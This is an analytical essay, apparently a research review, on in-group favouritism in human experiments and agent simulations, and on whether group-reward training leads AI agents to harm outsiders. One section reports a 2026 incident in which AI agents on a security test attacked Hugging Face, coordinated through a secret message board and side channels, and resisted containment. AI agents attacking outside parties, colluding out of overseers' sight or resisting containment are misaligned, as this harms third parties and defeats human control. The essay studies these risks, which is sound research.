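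The men in the 2009 experiment are better evidence for defenders of parochial altruism. If men help insiders with no prospect of a return, perhaps their ancestors' conflicts left them ready to side with their own group. Yamagishi and Mifune accept something like this, drawing on the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides, who argued in 1988 that people help form large coalitions because large coalitions win. But a man who attacks the other side without knowing that his companions will follow is likely to get killed for nothing. So a psychology shaped by conflict might lead men to show solidarity whenever a rival group is around, without leading them to attack it unprompted. On this reading, war could explain part of men's favouritism without that favouritism involving any hatred of outsiders.

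### Coloured agents on a grid

Reciprocity needs memory and gossip, but Hammond and Axelrod (2006) built a simulation in which favouritism spreads among agents that have neither. Each agent has a visible tag, such as a colour, and inherits a fixed rule for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and whether to help neighbours of other colours. That gives four strategies. Humanitarians help everybody, ethnocentrics help only their own colour, "traitorous" agents help only other colours, and selfish agents help nobody.

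Mouri and Shultz (2015), in *Cooperative Intergroup Mating Can Overcome Ethnocentrism in Diverse Populations*, extended this kind of simulation. Their grid has 50 by 50 cells, and its opposite edges are joined. Each quarter of the grid starts with 48 agents of one colour, and the colour differs between quarters.

1. Each agent plays a one-off prisoner's dilemma with each of its neighbours, of which there can be up to eight. Helping costs c and gives the neighbour b. Mouri and Shultz fix b at 0.1 and try values of c from 0.01 to 0.1.
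2. The agent adds its gains and losses to its reproductive potential, which starts every cycle at 0.12.
3. Agents reproduce with a probability that depends on this potential, and the offspring take empty cells next door. In the ordinary version an offspring is a clone, with its parent's colour and strategy.
4. Each agent dies with a probability of 1%.

The third step matters most. Because offspring settle next to their parents, an agent's neighbours tend to be copies of it. Suppose, for example, that c = 0.02 and an agent on a straight border between two colours has five neighbours of its own colour and three ethnocentric neighbours of the other colour. The third column of the table gives the agent's reproductive potential if it is the only one of its type and its five same-colour neighbours help their own colour. The last column gives its potential once its offspring have replaced those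 five neighbours.

| Strategy | Whom it helps | Alone among helpful neighbours | Surrounded by its offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | nobody | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Traitorous | other colours | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Ethnocentric | own colour | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Humanitarian | everybody | 0.46 | 0.46 |

A lone selfish agent does best because it takes help and gives none. But its offspring are selfish too, and once they fill the neighbourhood, no helpers are left to take from. Patches of agents that help each other keep growing. On the border of a patch, an ethnocentric agent also does better than a humanitarian one by 0.06, the amount the humanitarian loses by helping three neighbours who give nothing back. When Mouri and Shultz had their agents reproduce by cloning, ethnocentrism was the most common strategy until helpers had to give up so much that selfishness replaced it. Humanitarians did not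 dominate, however much or little helpers had to give up.

Kay and colleagues made a similar point about other models of altruism. Agents that reproduce locally end up helping relatives, and here they can use colour to recognise likely relatives.

Hammond and Axelrod argued that favouritism allows groups to sustain cooperation among their members. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, a later article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, disputes this. When its author removed the groups from the simulation, more cooperation evolved. That makes sense if clustering protects cooperation, since an agent surrounded by its own offspring doesn't need group colours to find them. The article also shows that Hammond and Axelrod's findings depend on their assumptions about geography. Their simulation therefore shows that favouritism can evolve where agents can see group membership, but gives little support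 to the claim that cooperation depends on favouritism.

Agents in these simulations cannot harm each other. The worst an ethnocentric agent does is keep 0.02 for itself instead of giving an outsider 0.1. It behaves like someone whose weight α is above c/b, here 0.2, and whose weight γ is below it, so it need not be hostile.

A defender of the war account can object that because the agents have no way to attack, the simulation can't show whether hostility would have evolved if they could. The defender can add that the groups still compete for territory, as they do in Choi and Bowles's model, though without the killing. Empty cells are limited, and a colour that grows faster takes cells that other colours would have filled. Mouri and Shultz themselves say that ethnocentrism strengthens competition between groups.

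### When parents come from different groups

Mouri and Shultz tested whether ethnocentrism would still win if agents had two parents who could come from different groups. They paired each agent with a random neighbour and let the pair mate if at least one was willing to help the other. A mating pair's chance of having an offspring was the average of their reproductive potentials. The offspring inherited how to treat insiders and how to treat outsiders separately, each from a randomly chosen parent.

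When the cost of helping was below 0.4 of the benefit, humanitarians became the most common type. At 0.4 and above, ethnocentrics did. The border case shows roughly why. An ethnocentric agent facing three ethnocentrics of another colour can't mate with them, because neither side is willing to help, so only five of its eight possible partners are eligible. A humanitarian can mate with all eight. With c = 0.02, the ethnocentric's potential of 0.52 times five-eighths is about 0.33, which is less than the humanitarian's 0.46. With c = 0.06 the comparison reverses, to 0.20 against 0.14. (This leaves out the partner's potential, so it explains the direction of the result and not the exact threshold.)

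Humanitarians won when children of mixed parentage took the colour of one parent or formed a new group of their own. But when the children counted as members of both parents' groups, the borders almost vanished and ethnocentrics were the most common type except at the two highest costs. Ethnocentric agents then had hardly any outsiders to exclude, so their success was not necessarily a defeat for tolerance.

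Mouri and Shultz also ran three controls, in which agents cloned themselves, mated only within their own colour, or mated with neighbours regardless of whether either would help. Humanitarians did not dominate in any of them. Overall cooperation was highest when agents mated only within their own colour, so openness to outsiders succeeded in the main simulation by bringing more mates rather than by producing the most cooperation.

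These agents, too, can only give or withhold help. Supporters of the war account can fairly reply that mating between groups doesn't have to be peaceful. In Lehmann and Feldman's model, men gain mates by defeating the men of another group, and belligerence spreads as a result. Mouri and Shultz assume that an agent gets a partner from another group only if one of the two is helpful. Their result applies when helpfulness is the way to find a mate in another group, but it doesn't show how often that was true in prehistory.

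### Blaming a whole group for one person

Neither reciprocity nor the grid explains why people would start to distrust outsiders who had behaved well. Montrey and Shultz (2019), in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, trace such distrust to out-group homogeneity bias, the tendency to find outsiders harder to tell apart than insiders. They simulate agents that have this bias and learn from experience.

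It has 1,000 agents, each connected to 10 random others and assigned at random to one of two groups. Connected agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma in which helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3. Nothing is inherited, so favouritism can't evolve and can appear only through learning. For each partner, an agent keeps two estimates:

- p, the chance that the partner helps when the agent helps;
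- q, the chance that the partner helps when the agent refuses.

Each estimate is the number of times the partner helped in that situation plus 1, divided by the number of times the situation arose plus 2, so both start at one half. The agent helps if 3p − 1 is greater than 3q, that is, if p exceeds q by more than one third.

At first p and q are equal, so every agent refuses to help. After five mutual refusals, an agent's q for that partner has fallen to one seventh while its p is still one half. The gap is now just over a third, so the agent tries helping. If the partner does the same, p rises and the two settle into cooperation. About 84% of choices end up cooperative, and agents treat insiders and outsiders alike.

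The biased agents follow the same rule, but they keep a single p and a single q for the whole out-group, as if it were one person. This helps cooperation at first, because about five of an agent's ten partners are outsiders, so the agent sees five refusals almost at once and quickly starts to cooperate with all of them. Montrey and Shultz do find an early spike in cooperation with outsiders.

The spike doesn't last. Refusals keep occurring because agents make mistakes 1% of the time and because each agent has a 1% chance per round of being replaced by an inexperienced newcomer. When an insider refuses to help, an agent lowers its estimate for that insider alone, and the two can repair the relationship. When an outsider refuses, the agent lowers its estimate for the entire out-group. If that estimate falls far enough, the agent also stops helping other outsiders who had done nothing wrong.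 Each of them then sees an unprovoked refusal and lowers its own estimate for the agent's whole group. Refusals spread through both groups this way, and cooperation between them collapses while cooperation within them continues.

Three changes weaken the effect. Raising the benefit of help relative to its cost makes agents more willing to risk cooperating again. With more groups in the population, fewer of an agent's partners share a group, so one refusal affects fewer relationships. Giving each agent fewer partners also weakens the effect when there are many groups, but makes little difference when there are only two, even if each agent has just three partners.

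The agents withhold help from outsiders without wishing them harm, though the result looks a lot like a feud in which each side remembers the other as having started it. Each agent acts only to increase its own payoff. When Montrey and Shultz describe one as "punishing" a group, they mean that it has stopped expecting anything from that group.

The simulation explains less about minimal groups than Montrey and Shultz suggest. Participants in those experiments often play a single round with a stranger, while the simulated agents need several rounds before they favour anybody, and early on they cooperate more readily with outsiders than with insiders. For the simulation to explain the participants' behaviour, people would have to arrive at the laboratory with an existing distrust of groups. The simulation also shows the bias at its most extreme, because real people can usually tell some outsiders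 apart.

A defender of the war account could treat all this as a first step that the account was missing. Montrey and Shultz show that ordinary learners with poor perception can reach the equivalent of a hostile contact in Choi and Bowles's model without any inherited hostility. Their simulation includes no process that turns a refusal to trade into a raid, and the defender can say that this is what needs explaining.

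### Attachment and hostility with separate causes

The social psychologist Brewer (1999) takes up that last step, from not helping outsiders to attacking them. In *The Psychology of Prejudice*, she argues that attachment to the in-group comes first and has its own cause, and that hostility arises only when something else is added. The sociologist William Graham Sumner took the opposing view in 1906, writing that "the exigencies of war with outsiders are what make peace inside". He thought that loyalty within a group and hatred of others grow together out of conflict over scarce resources. Brewer sides with the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1954 that people can love their own group while feeling anything from mild warmth to hatred towards others.

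Brewer traces this attachment to what she calls obligatory interdependence. Humans lost the strength and instincts that would let them survive alone, and came to rely on each other for food, information and help. But somebody who trusts everyone will be exploited. A group with a clear boundary solves this problem because members can trust each other, even if they have never met, while taking that risk only with people who owe them the same trust. This resembles Yamagishi's theory, but Brewer adds a psychological motive. People want both to belong and to be distinct, so they become most attached to groups that are large enough to include them and small enough to exclude others. Neither need requires an enemy. The boundary requires only a difference between groups, which one East African informant described to her research team as "we have our ways and they have their ways".

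Her main evidence comes from a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa that she published with Donald Campbell in 1976. Almost all the groups rated themselves above every other group on qualities such as honesty and friendliness. If Sumner was right, the groups with the highest opinion of themselves should have kept the greatest social distance from outsiders, but the correlation was essentially zero. She also cites experiments with minimal groups in which participants favoured insiders when handing out rewards but almost stopped doing so when handing out burdens.

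The zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With only 30 groups, it rules out a strong link between the two but not a modest one, such as a true correlation of 0.2 in either direction. Social distance is also not the same as hostility, since a group can keep away from its neighbours without wanting to attack them. A defender of the war account could also argue that if all 30 groups descend from the survivors of ancient wars, they may all have inherited both traits, and the remaining differences between them might be too small or too recent to reveal the link. That is possible, but then surveys of living groups could hardly ever count against the theory.

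Brewer argues that much discrimination happens because people reserve trust, sympathy and the benefit of the doubt for insiders, and that outsiders suffer for it even if nobody hates them. When two groups want the same limited resource, whatever goes to an insider is lost to an outsider.

She also describes several ways attachment can turn into hostility. Members of large groups may come to see their own customs as moral law and feel contempt for people who live differently. Contempt usually leads people to avoid outsiders, and two groups can despise each other for generations without fighting. But contempt can become hatred when social change forces the groups together. Groups that share values may compete over which of them lives up to those values best. Leaders who want power can exploit these tendencies by persuading their followers that outsiders are dangerous.

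Brewer thinks that a common goal can worsen relations between groups. A shared task brings insiders together because they already trust each other. But when two groups don't trust each other, a shared task makes them depend on each other, and each has to worry that the other will take advantage.

Hostility between groups can also build up from personal dislikes. Kułakowski, Krawczyk and Gawroński (2018), in *Hate*, simulate a community in which everyone likes or dislikes everyone else to some random degree. Two people's relationship improves if most others are friends of both or enemies of both, and worsens if most are friends of one and enemies of the other. The community ends up as two camps, friendly inside and hostile to each other, although nobody has fought over anything. When started from data on friendships in a 34-member karate club, the same rule reproduced exactly how the club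 later split. The simulation shows how scattered dislikes can line up along a boundary, but it doesn't explain where they come from, because the simulated people dislike some of the others from the start.

Of the causes of hostility Brewer discusses, threat brings her closest to the war account. She accepts that when people believe another group endangers them, loyalty to their own side and hostility to the other rise together. She cites a study of Black South Africans by Duckitt and Mphuthing (1998), in which those who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes towards Afrikaners, but not towards English-speaking whites or whites in general. Duckitt and Mphuthing concluded that the link appears only where people see a conflict. A defender of the war account can accept this too, and argue that for most of prehistory groups were usually in conflict.

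## Two views of what group reward teaches learning agents

People seem to need some provocation, such as a threat or a rivalry, as well as loyalty to their own group before they attack others. Learning agents may need less, because group reward leaves out outsiders' welfare. On one view, agents with group reward will harm outsiders whenever their team gains by it, in training and afterwards. On the opposing view, harming outsiders often doesn't benefit the team for long, and where it does, designers can change the reward.

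### The argument for expecting harm

The argument has four premises.

1. Group reward gives outsiders' payoffs no weight.
2. Training finds whatever behaviour raises the reward.
3. Some environments let a team gain by harming outsiders.
4. Agents carry the habits they learned in training into new settings.

The claim about weights is true by definition. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023) defines team reward the same way. If an act brings a team of m agents a total gain of g and causes outsiders a total loss of h, the team's average reward rises by g/m. That average does not depend on h, so training favours the act whenever g is above zero, however large h is. In a team of five, a gain of 1 raises each agent's reward by 0.2 whether the outsiders lose 1 or a million.

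A selfish agent also ignores h, but group reward makes an agent willing to harm outsiders for somebody else's benefit. Suppose an act lowers the agent's own reward by 1, raises its only teammate's by 3 and lowers an outsider's by 100. A selfish agent won't do it, because it would lose 1. An agent trained on group reward will, because its signal rises by (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Like the soldier, it makes a sacrifice and attacks an outsider, but it does so without ill will.

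Opportunities to gain at outsiders' expense are easy to find. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives a general reason, arguing that when several optimising systems share an environment, their interactions have effects that no single system's objective accounts for. The Harvest game is a small example. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues put five agents in a field where each apple gives a reward of 1 and apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. If the agents strip a patch bare, it never recovers. Each agent can also fire a beam that takes 50 from the reward of the agent it hits and 1 from the shooter's.

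Hughes and colleagues gave every agent its own reward. The table covers a different case, in which six agents play in two teams of three and one agent fines a rival. It shows how much the fining agent's signal changes when the fine has no other effect, and when it drives the rival away from two apples that the fining agent's team eats instead.

| Signal | Fine wins no apples | Fine wins two apples from the rival |
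|---|---|---|
| Group reward | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| Relative group reward | +16.3 | +17.7 |
| System reward | −8.5 | −8.5 |

With group reward, the agent scores higher by firing whenever the shot wins its team more than one apple. That threshold would be the same if the fine were 5,000.

### Reward for beating a rival

With relative group reward, the agent in the table scores higher by firing even when its team gets no apples. The reward is the team's average minus the rival team's average, so an act that adds g to the total of the agent's team of m agents and takes h from the total of a rival team of k agents changes the reward by g/m + h/k. When the teams are the same size, this change is positive whenever the rivals lose more than the agent's own team does. Harming the rivals therefore becomes a goal, and the agent will accept a smaller loss to its own team to achieve it.

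OpenAI used a signal of this kind to train agents for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight. Berner, Brockman, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, subtracted the average of the enemies' rewards from each hero's reward. A setting called team spirit controlled how much the heroes shared. At 0 each hero kept its own reward, and at 1 all five split everything equally, which was the setting they ultimately cared about. A team spirit of 1 corresponds to α = 1 and γ = −1. This signal suits a game that only one team can win, but where both teams could prosper, it gives each a reason to stop the other from prospering.

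In a small experiment, Hughes and colleagues trained some agents on a reward that falls whenever another player is ahead, a crude model of envy. Two players sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer player could press a button that removed all the apples the richer one had not yet collected. Pressing it brought the poorer player nothing. Agents with an ordinary selfish reward left the button alone, and the envious ones pressed it. The players were not in teams, but a team reward that included the same comparison would favour the same choice.

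### Partners who may or may not be teammates

An agent can also hurt an outsider by refusing help. Radke and colleagues work out when an agent rewarded only as part of a team will help a partner whose team it doesn't know. In their prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates loses c and its partner gains b, where b is larger than c. The partner is a teammate with probability t and an outsider otherwise.

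- If the partner is a teammate, the agent's reward is the average of the two payoffs. Cooperating takes c from the agent and gives b to the teammate, so the average rises by (b − c)/2.
- If the partner is an outsider, the agent counts only its own payoff, which falls by c.

On average, then, cooperating changes the agent's reward by

t(b − c)/2 − (1 − t)c.

This is zero or more when t(b + c)/2 ≥ c, or

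t ≥ 2c/(b + c).

The partner's choice doesn't affect whether an agent should cooperate, because cooperating changes the payoffs by the same amounts either way. With b = 5, cooperating is at least as good as defecting only if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least 1/3 when c = 1, 4/7 when c = 2 and 3/4 when c = 3.

The threshold depends on how payoffs are averaged. The calculation halves the payoffs when the partner is a teammate but not when the partner is an outsider. A loss to an outsider therefore weighs twice as much as it would under Radke and colleagues' definition of team reward, in which the agent receives the average over its whole team in both cases. Under that definition, cooperating adds b − c to the team's total when the partner is a teammate and subtracts c when the partner is an outsider, so the condition becomes tb ≥ c, or t ≥ c/b. For the three costs, the threshold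 is 1/5, 2/5 and 3/5.

The choice of threshold affects how to interpret their experiments, which combine these costs with teammate probabilities of 0.06, 0.2 and 0.5. Under the threshold 2c/(b + c), an agent should cooperate in only one of the nine combinations, t = 0.5 and c = 1. Under the threshold c/b, it should also cooperate when t = 0.5 and c = 2, and when t = 0.2 and c = 1 it does equally well whether or not it cooperates.

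Radke and colleagues also give a condition for cooperation among agents whose reward mixes their own, their team's and the whole system's results. Its terms seem to be on different scales, because the last steps of the derivation divide the team's term by (b + c)/2 and leave the other two unchanged. With b = 5, c = 1, an even chance of meeting a teammate and a reward that is part selfish and part team, the published condition implies that cooperation stops being the better choice once the selfish part exceeds 1/7. If all the terms are on the same scale, the limit is 1/3. The mistake, if it is one, doesn't affect the threshold for a pure team reward.

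Once the agent can see its partner's team, it gains (b − c)/2 by helping a teammate and saves c by refusing an outsider, so it does both, however often it meets either. An agent that can't see its partner's team has a reason to help outsiders, because any partner might be a teammate. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, derived the same threshold earlier. In both papers the agents can see their partner's team, so the theory predicts that they will refuse outsiders, but many of the trained agents learned to help them.

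### Whether the habit would outlast training

The premise that agents carry their habits into new settings is the hardest to check, and an incident in July 2026 has made it newly relevant. Some AI agents that OpenAI was running on a difficult cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found one another on a secret message board, and some began risking their own chance of success to help the group.

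The test had no shared score, so an agent that gave up its own result got nothing for it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, offers group reward as the explanation. Suppose that five agents each have a 20% chance of solving a hard problem alone, and that each receives the total number of correct answers as its reward. On average, the group gets one correct answer. If one agent gives up its own answer to explore, and its findings raise the other four agents' chances to 50%, the average rises to two. Shared reward in training would favour that sacrifice, and the model might keep making it in a test without a shared score.

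According to OpenAI's report on the incident, which the post quotes, agents without tools for working together had in rare cases found side channels for collaborating during training. OpenAI believed this behaviour began as a generalisation from multi-agent training. This is good evidence that habits of cooperation can spread beyond the setting where agents learned them. It is much weaker evidence for the role of group reward, because the quoted passages don't specify the reward OpenAI used, and the post presents its explanation as a hypothesis.

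One commenter proposed that agents may sacrifice their own score even without group reward, if training teaches them to follow instructions from a coordinating agent. If group reward is the cause, agents should sacrifice more when they expect the group to benefit more, whereas if obedience is the cause, they should sacrifice more when they receive clearer orders and more pressure from recruiters. The commenter found examples of both in a report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote on the incident.

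Another LessWrong post, *Liquid intelligence*, uses a small test to argue against group reward as the explanation. In a public goods game, GPT-5.6 Sol, a model involved in the incident, differed only slightly from the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano in its willingness to cooperate with copies of itself. The writer thinks a model with group training should have stood out. But a short public goods game is very unlike a long search for answers on a shared message board, so a habit of cooperation learned in group training might not have appeared there. The writer's own explanation is that training rewards the model behind all the agents and gives it no reason to distinguish firmly between itself and others, so an agent may treat text from another agent as part of its own work.

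The same post asks why agents that were so generous to each other did not cooperate with the humans who ran the company. Group reward would easily explain this if the humans were never on the team, but so would several other things, including the humans' attempts to keep the agents inside the test.

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, suggest a way to tell whether an agent helps copies of itself because it values the group's success for its own sake or because the copies happen to share its goals. An experimenter can give a copy a reward opposed to the agent's own. The agent should keep helping if it values the group, and stop if it was helping only because their goals matched. No account of the Hugging Face incident includes that comparison, since the agents there all had much the same goals.

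Perrault and Wilder's own tests suggest that habits learned in training only weakly shape how current models behave. In a simulated economy, GPT-5.6 Sol became much less willing to give up anything for other models when the prompt described a repeated evaluation scored on average earnings. They say that current dispositions are not "very sticky", but they expect developers to build more durable ones, because an agent that works alone for long periods has to behave consistently. The premise that habits carry over may therefore be less likely to hold for today's models than for later ones.

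Researchers might instead try to estimate an agent's weights from its behavior. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes a method that scores agents on a scale close to γ. An agent scores −1 if it values harming others as much as its own welfare, 0 if it ignores others' welfare, and 1 if it values their welfare as much as its own. However, the method assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards everybody, and a parochial agent would need separate scores for insiders and outsiders.

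### The argument against expecting harm

People who doubt that group reward leads to harm can accept that it gives outsiders no weight. They can still dispute that agents will discover harmful behaviour during training, that this behaviour will increase the group's reward, and that designers will leave the reward unchanged.

Training often fails to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. With a shared reward, an idle agent collects the same amount as its hard-working teammates, so it learns little about which of its acts helped. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem, and Hughes and colleagues cite it as one reason that simply optimising group reward works badly. The same problem makes a complicated joint attack hard to learn. But better training methods would remove this obstacle, and some kinds of harm, such as firing a beam, are very simple.

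Repeated dealings give a sturdier reason. Suppose that an agent with group reward plays the prisoner's dilemma with the same outsider over and over. The outsider cooperates until the agent refuses once, and never cooperates again after that. Let d be the weight the agent puts on the next round's reward relative to this round's, so that d = 0.9 means that a reward one round later counts for 90% as much. If the agent always cooperates, it earns b − c in every round, worth (b − c)/(1 − d) in total. If it refuses now, it earns b once and then nothing. Cooperating is at least as good when

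(b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ b, which simplifies to d ≥ c/b.

With b = 5, d must be at least 0.2 for a cost of 1, 0.4 for a cost of 2 and 0.6 for a cost of 3. Group reward divides both sides of this condition by team size, so the condition stays the same. The agent still gives no weight to the outsider's welfare and cooperates because its team earns more that way.

Group reward can make an agent more careful than selfishness would. Suppose all m members of a team have such dealings with outsiders, who respond to one refusal by cutting off the whole team. An agent that refuses saves c once, but its team loses m(b − c) in every later round. Cooperation is then worthwhile when d ≥ c/(c + m(b − c)). In a team of five with b = 5 and c = 3, that threshold is about 0.23, compared with 0.6 for a selfish agent, which ignores its teammates' losses. The drawback is that one mistake also ends all cooperation with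 the outsiders, much as it did in Montrey and Shultz's simulation when agents blamed a whole group for one refusal.

Cooperation can last under these conditions, but so can mutual refusal, because neither player has a reason to change. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes one way self-interested learners can move from mutual refusal to cooperation. The researchers first trained an agent against a varied pool of simple opponents, and it learned to adapt to whichever one it met. They then trained a second agent against the first, and it learned to exploit the first agent's adaptability to extort cooperation on unfair terms. When two extortionists trained against each other, the pressure each put on the other pushed both towards cooperation.

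Cooperation of this kind protects only outsiders who can retaliate. An outsider has no leverage if it has nothing the team needs or can't find out who harmed it. For example, a person who never learns which agent deleted their files can't refuse to deal with that agent again. A team that can disable an outsider completely also has no retaliation to fear, so repeated dealings may deter the greatest harms least.

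### Giving outsiders a share of the reward

A designer can protect weak outsiders by changing the reward signal. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes a common method that mixes an agent's own reward with the average reward of everyone in the environment, so that harm to the collective also lowers the agent's reward. A designer can do the same with a team's reward by making the signal a share s of system reward and a share 1 − s of group reward.

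Take six agents in teams of two, and an act that brings the agent's team 1 and costs the outsiders 5. The team's average rises by 1/2. The system's average falls by 4/6, or 2/3, because everyone together loses 4. The agent's signal changes by

(1 − s)/2 − 2s/3,

which is negative once s exceeds 3/7. Below that share the agent still does the harm, and above it the agent refuses.

At s = 3/7, an agent values an outsider's payoff at one-fifth of a teammate's (α = 1, γ = 0.2), so a harm of 5 to outsiders exactly cancels a gain of 1 to the team. A designer can therefore choose γ by setting s, but the s required depends on the size of the population. With 20 agents in the environment instead of six, the same act still increases the agent's reward until s reaches 5/7, and with 100 agents until s reaches about 93%, because the system's average spreads the harm over more agents. If the designer adds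 rewards up instead of averaging them, s = 1/5 is enough to cancel the gain in a population of any size.

System reward also does not discourage theft that only transfers reward. If the team gains 1 and an outsider loses 1, the system's average stays the same while the team's average rises, so the agent steals at any share of system reward below 100%. Mixing in system reward does discourage waste and destruction, but a designer who wants to prevent theft has to add something else, such as a penalty.

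Designers can't always obtain the group's reward. Radke and colleagues point out that purely pro-social agents may not be possible when different manufacturers build the agents or when some participants are human. Hughes and colleagues add that privacy may make the collective reward unavailable. They also note that agents trained on a joint reward receive more misleading signals as their number grows, because each gets credit for things it had no part in.

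The designer also decides who counts as the group by choosing which agents' rewards to average. If the average includes everyone, group reward is the same as system reward. Someone who trains agents to schedule deliveries could include customers' results in the team's average alongside the company's. Customers have no built-in reward that a program can read, so the designer needs a substitute, such as a satisfaction score, and the agents will learn to raise that score. People who appear nowhere in the training environment have no weight even under system reward.

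Not every designer will want a wide group. A company that trains agents to negotiate against other companies has a reason to leave those companies out of the group. Designers can avoid the problem, but whether they do depends on what they are paid to build.

### Whether the comparison with evolution holds

Under group reward, all teammates receive the same reward, so altruists lose nothing to free riders inside their own group. In Choi and Bowles's model of altruism and hostility in people, hostility sustains altruism because war makes up for such losses. The model is therefore not a good reason to expect hostility from group-rewarded agents.

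In the 2007 model's public goods game, a contributor ends up about 0.009 worse off, but if each of the 26 members received the group's average payoff instead of their own, contributing would raise the contributor's reward by about 0.0004. Group reward produces the altruism directly, without the evolutionary mechanism, and the model gives no reason to expect hostility to accompany it. Agents may still harm outsiders simply because doing so sometimes raises their reward.

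Copies of one model are an even clearer case. The LessWrong post on reward sacrifice compares their behaviour to kin selection, in which an animal that dies to save four relatives, each with a 50% chance of carrying the same gene, leaves on average two copies of the gene instead of one. Agents that run on the same model share all their learned settings, so they are more like clones than ordinary relatives. Training changes all of them at once, so no free-riding variety can spread at the others' expense. On Kay and colleagues' account, altruism depends on relatedness, so these conditions are about as favourable to it as possible. The same account suggests that the agents' generosity might not extend to humans or another company's agents, which aren't copies of them.

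The comparison with war becomes somewhat more convincing when developers make teams compete and keep the winners. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) combined reinforcement learning with natural selection at more than one level during training, and its agents developed inclinations to cooperate that no designer had written in. Perrault and Wilder think group selection among highly autonomous agents could leave them with a lasting preference for their own group.

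Selection between teams need not favour hostility, though. If a developer scores each team in a separate environment and copies the best, a team can win only by producing more. If the teams share an environment, a team can also win by making the others produce less, which recreates the pressure towards hostility that war creates in the 2007 model. This can happen even when agents learn from plain group reward, because copying the best teams selects for relative success.

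That pressure depends on how many teams compete. Suppose a tournament has K teams of equal size and scores each team by its own average minus the average of everyone else. The weight on an outsider is then γ = −1/(K − 1). With two teams, γ is −1, and a team gets ahead by giving up 1 if its rival loses more than 1 as a result. With 20 teams, γ is about −0.05, and the same sacrifice helps only if the other teams lose more than 19 in total, because hurting one rival also helps the other 18. The pressure to harm opponents is therefore strongest in contests between two teams, like Dota 2.

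## Whether helping insiders and harming outsiders go together in people

The designer of a learning agent can choose separately how much weight the agent gives to teammates and to outsiders. For people, researchers have to infer both weights from behaviour and then test whether they go together. Choi and Bowles's theory implies that altruism and hostility should be common in the same populations. It is less clear whether the theory also implies that the most generous people should be the most hostile. In their simulation, children inherit the two traits independently, so every generation partly undoes any link war has created between them. A weak link between the traits in individuals would count against the theory but wouldn't refute it.

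People who have both traits may also not act on them together. Someone who dislikes outsiders may still help insiders in a way that harms nobody, when that option is available. De Dreu (2021) calls the harmless kind of help parochial cooperation and the harmful kind parochial competition, which correspond to weak and strong parochial altruism, respectively.

### Generous people and their treatment of outsiders

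Böhm and colleagues used dictator games to give each participant an altruism score and an outsider score. The outsider score comes from the games in which the participant's own payment is fixed, and it is higher for people who treat outsiders better compared with insiders. In the first three studies, people with high altruism scores also had high outsider scores, which is the opposite of what we would expect if helping insiders and harming outsiders were a single disposition.

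| Participants | Correlation between the two scores | Game played | Share of the differences in contributions that the scores explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171 German engineering and business students | 0.54 (0.43 two weeks later) | none | – |
| 193 fans of the rival football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 | 0.46 | intergroup prisoner's dilemma | 12% (harmful pool) |
| 425 American Democrats and Republicans | 0.54 | maximizing-difference game | 4% (harmful pool), 21% (peaceful pool) |

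The types that Böhm and colleagues assigned to people show the same pattern. Of the 2,156 pairs of scores from their five studies, 43% were altruistic and universalist, 14% altruistic and weakly parochial, 29% selfish and weakly parochial, and 8% selfish and universalist. So selfish people, who gave up little for anyone, favoured insiders more often than altruistic people did, and they did so when they lost nothing by it. These four combinations cover 94% of the pairs, so strong parochialism can account for at most about 6%.

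Part of the correlation may come from the method. Both scores are based on the same six ways of dividing money, so someone who likes equal splits will score high on both. The football fans divided money with "an unknown other person", not a fellow fan, so their altruism score measures kindness to people in general. In the American study, however, Böhm and colleagues compared unknown recipients with recipients from the participant's own party and found no difference in the altruism score.

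Both scores predicted harm. The football fans played in groups of three, and each had ten tokens, worth €1 apiece, to keep or put into the harmful pool. When the other score was the same, fans gave about 0.8 tokens more for every 10 points higher they scored on altruism, and about 0.6 more for every 10 points lower their outsider score was. Böhm and colleagues conclude that altruism and parochialism contribute to conflict separately, as the theory assumes. But the two scores, together with age and gender, explain only 12% of the differences in what fans gave. Knowing a fan's scores would typically make a guess about their contribution only about 6% closer.

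For the Americans, who could also help their party without harming the other, the figure for the harmful pool is 4%, and the effects are smaller. Ten more points of altruism went with about 0.2 more tokens in the harmful pool and 0.8 more in the peaceful one. The 0.2 overstates how much more harm generous people did, because it compares people with equal outsider scores, and generous people tend to have higher ones. If both scores vary about equally from person to person, someone with 10 more points of altruism will have about 5 more points on the outsider score, which lowers the harmful contribution by about 0.15. Generous and selfish people would then give almost the same amount to the harmful pool, and generous people would give much more to the peaceful one.

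The scores explain so little for several reasons. Each participant made a single decision, which depended partly on what they expected others to do, and the scores don't measure those expectations. Few people put much into the harmful pool when they had an alternative, so there was less variation to explain. Böhm and colleagues also didn't check whether the outsider score still predicts harm after accounting for a taste for social hierarchy. Among the students, people who liked hierarchy tended to have lower outsider scores (a correlation of −0.25).

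### How the measure changes the answer

An earlier experiment found no link between the two traits in either direction. Corr, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues (2015), in *An experiment on individual ‘parochial altruism’*, recruited 110 people at the University of East Anglia. They divided 48 of them into a red and a blue group, and the other 62 played without groups. Everyone played the public goods game and the trust game in pairs. In the trust game, one player sends some money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to send back.

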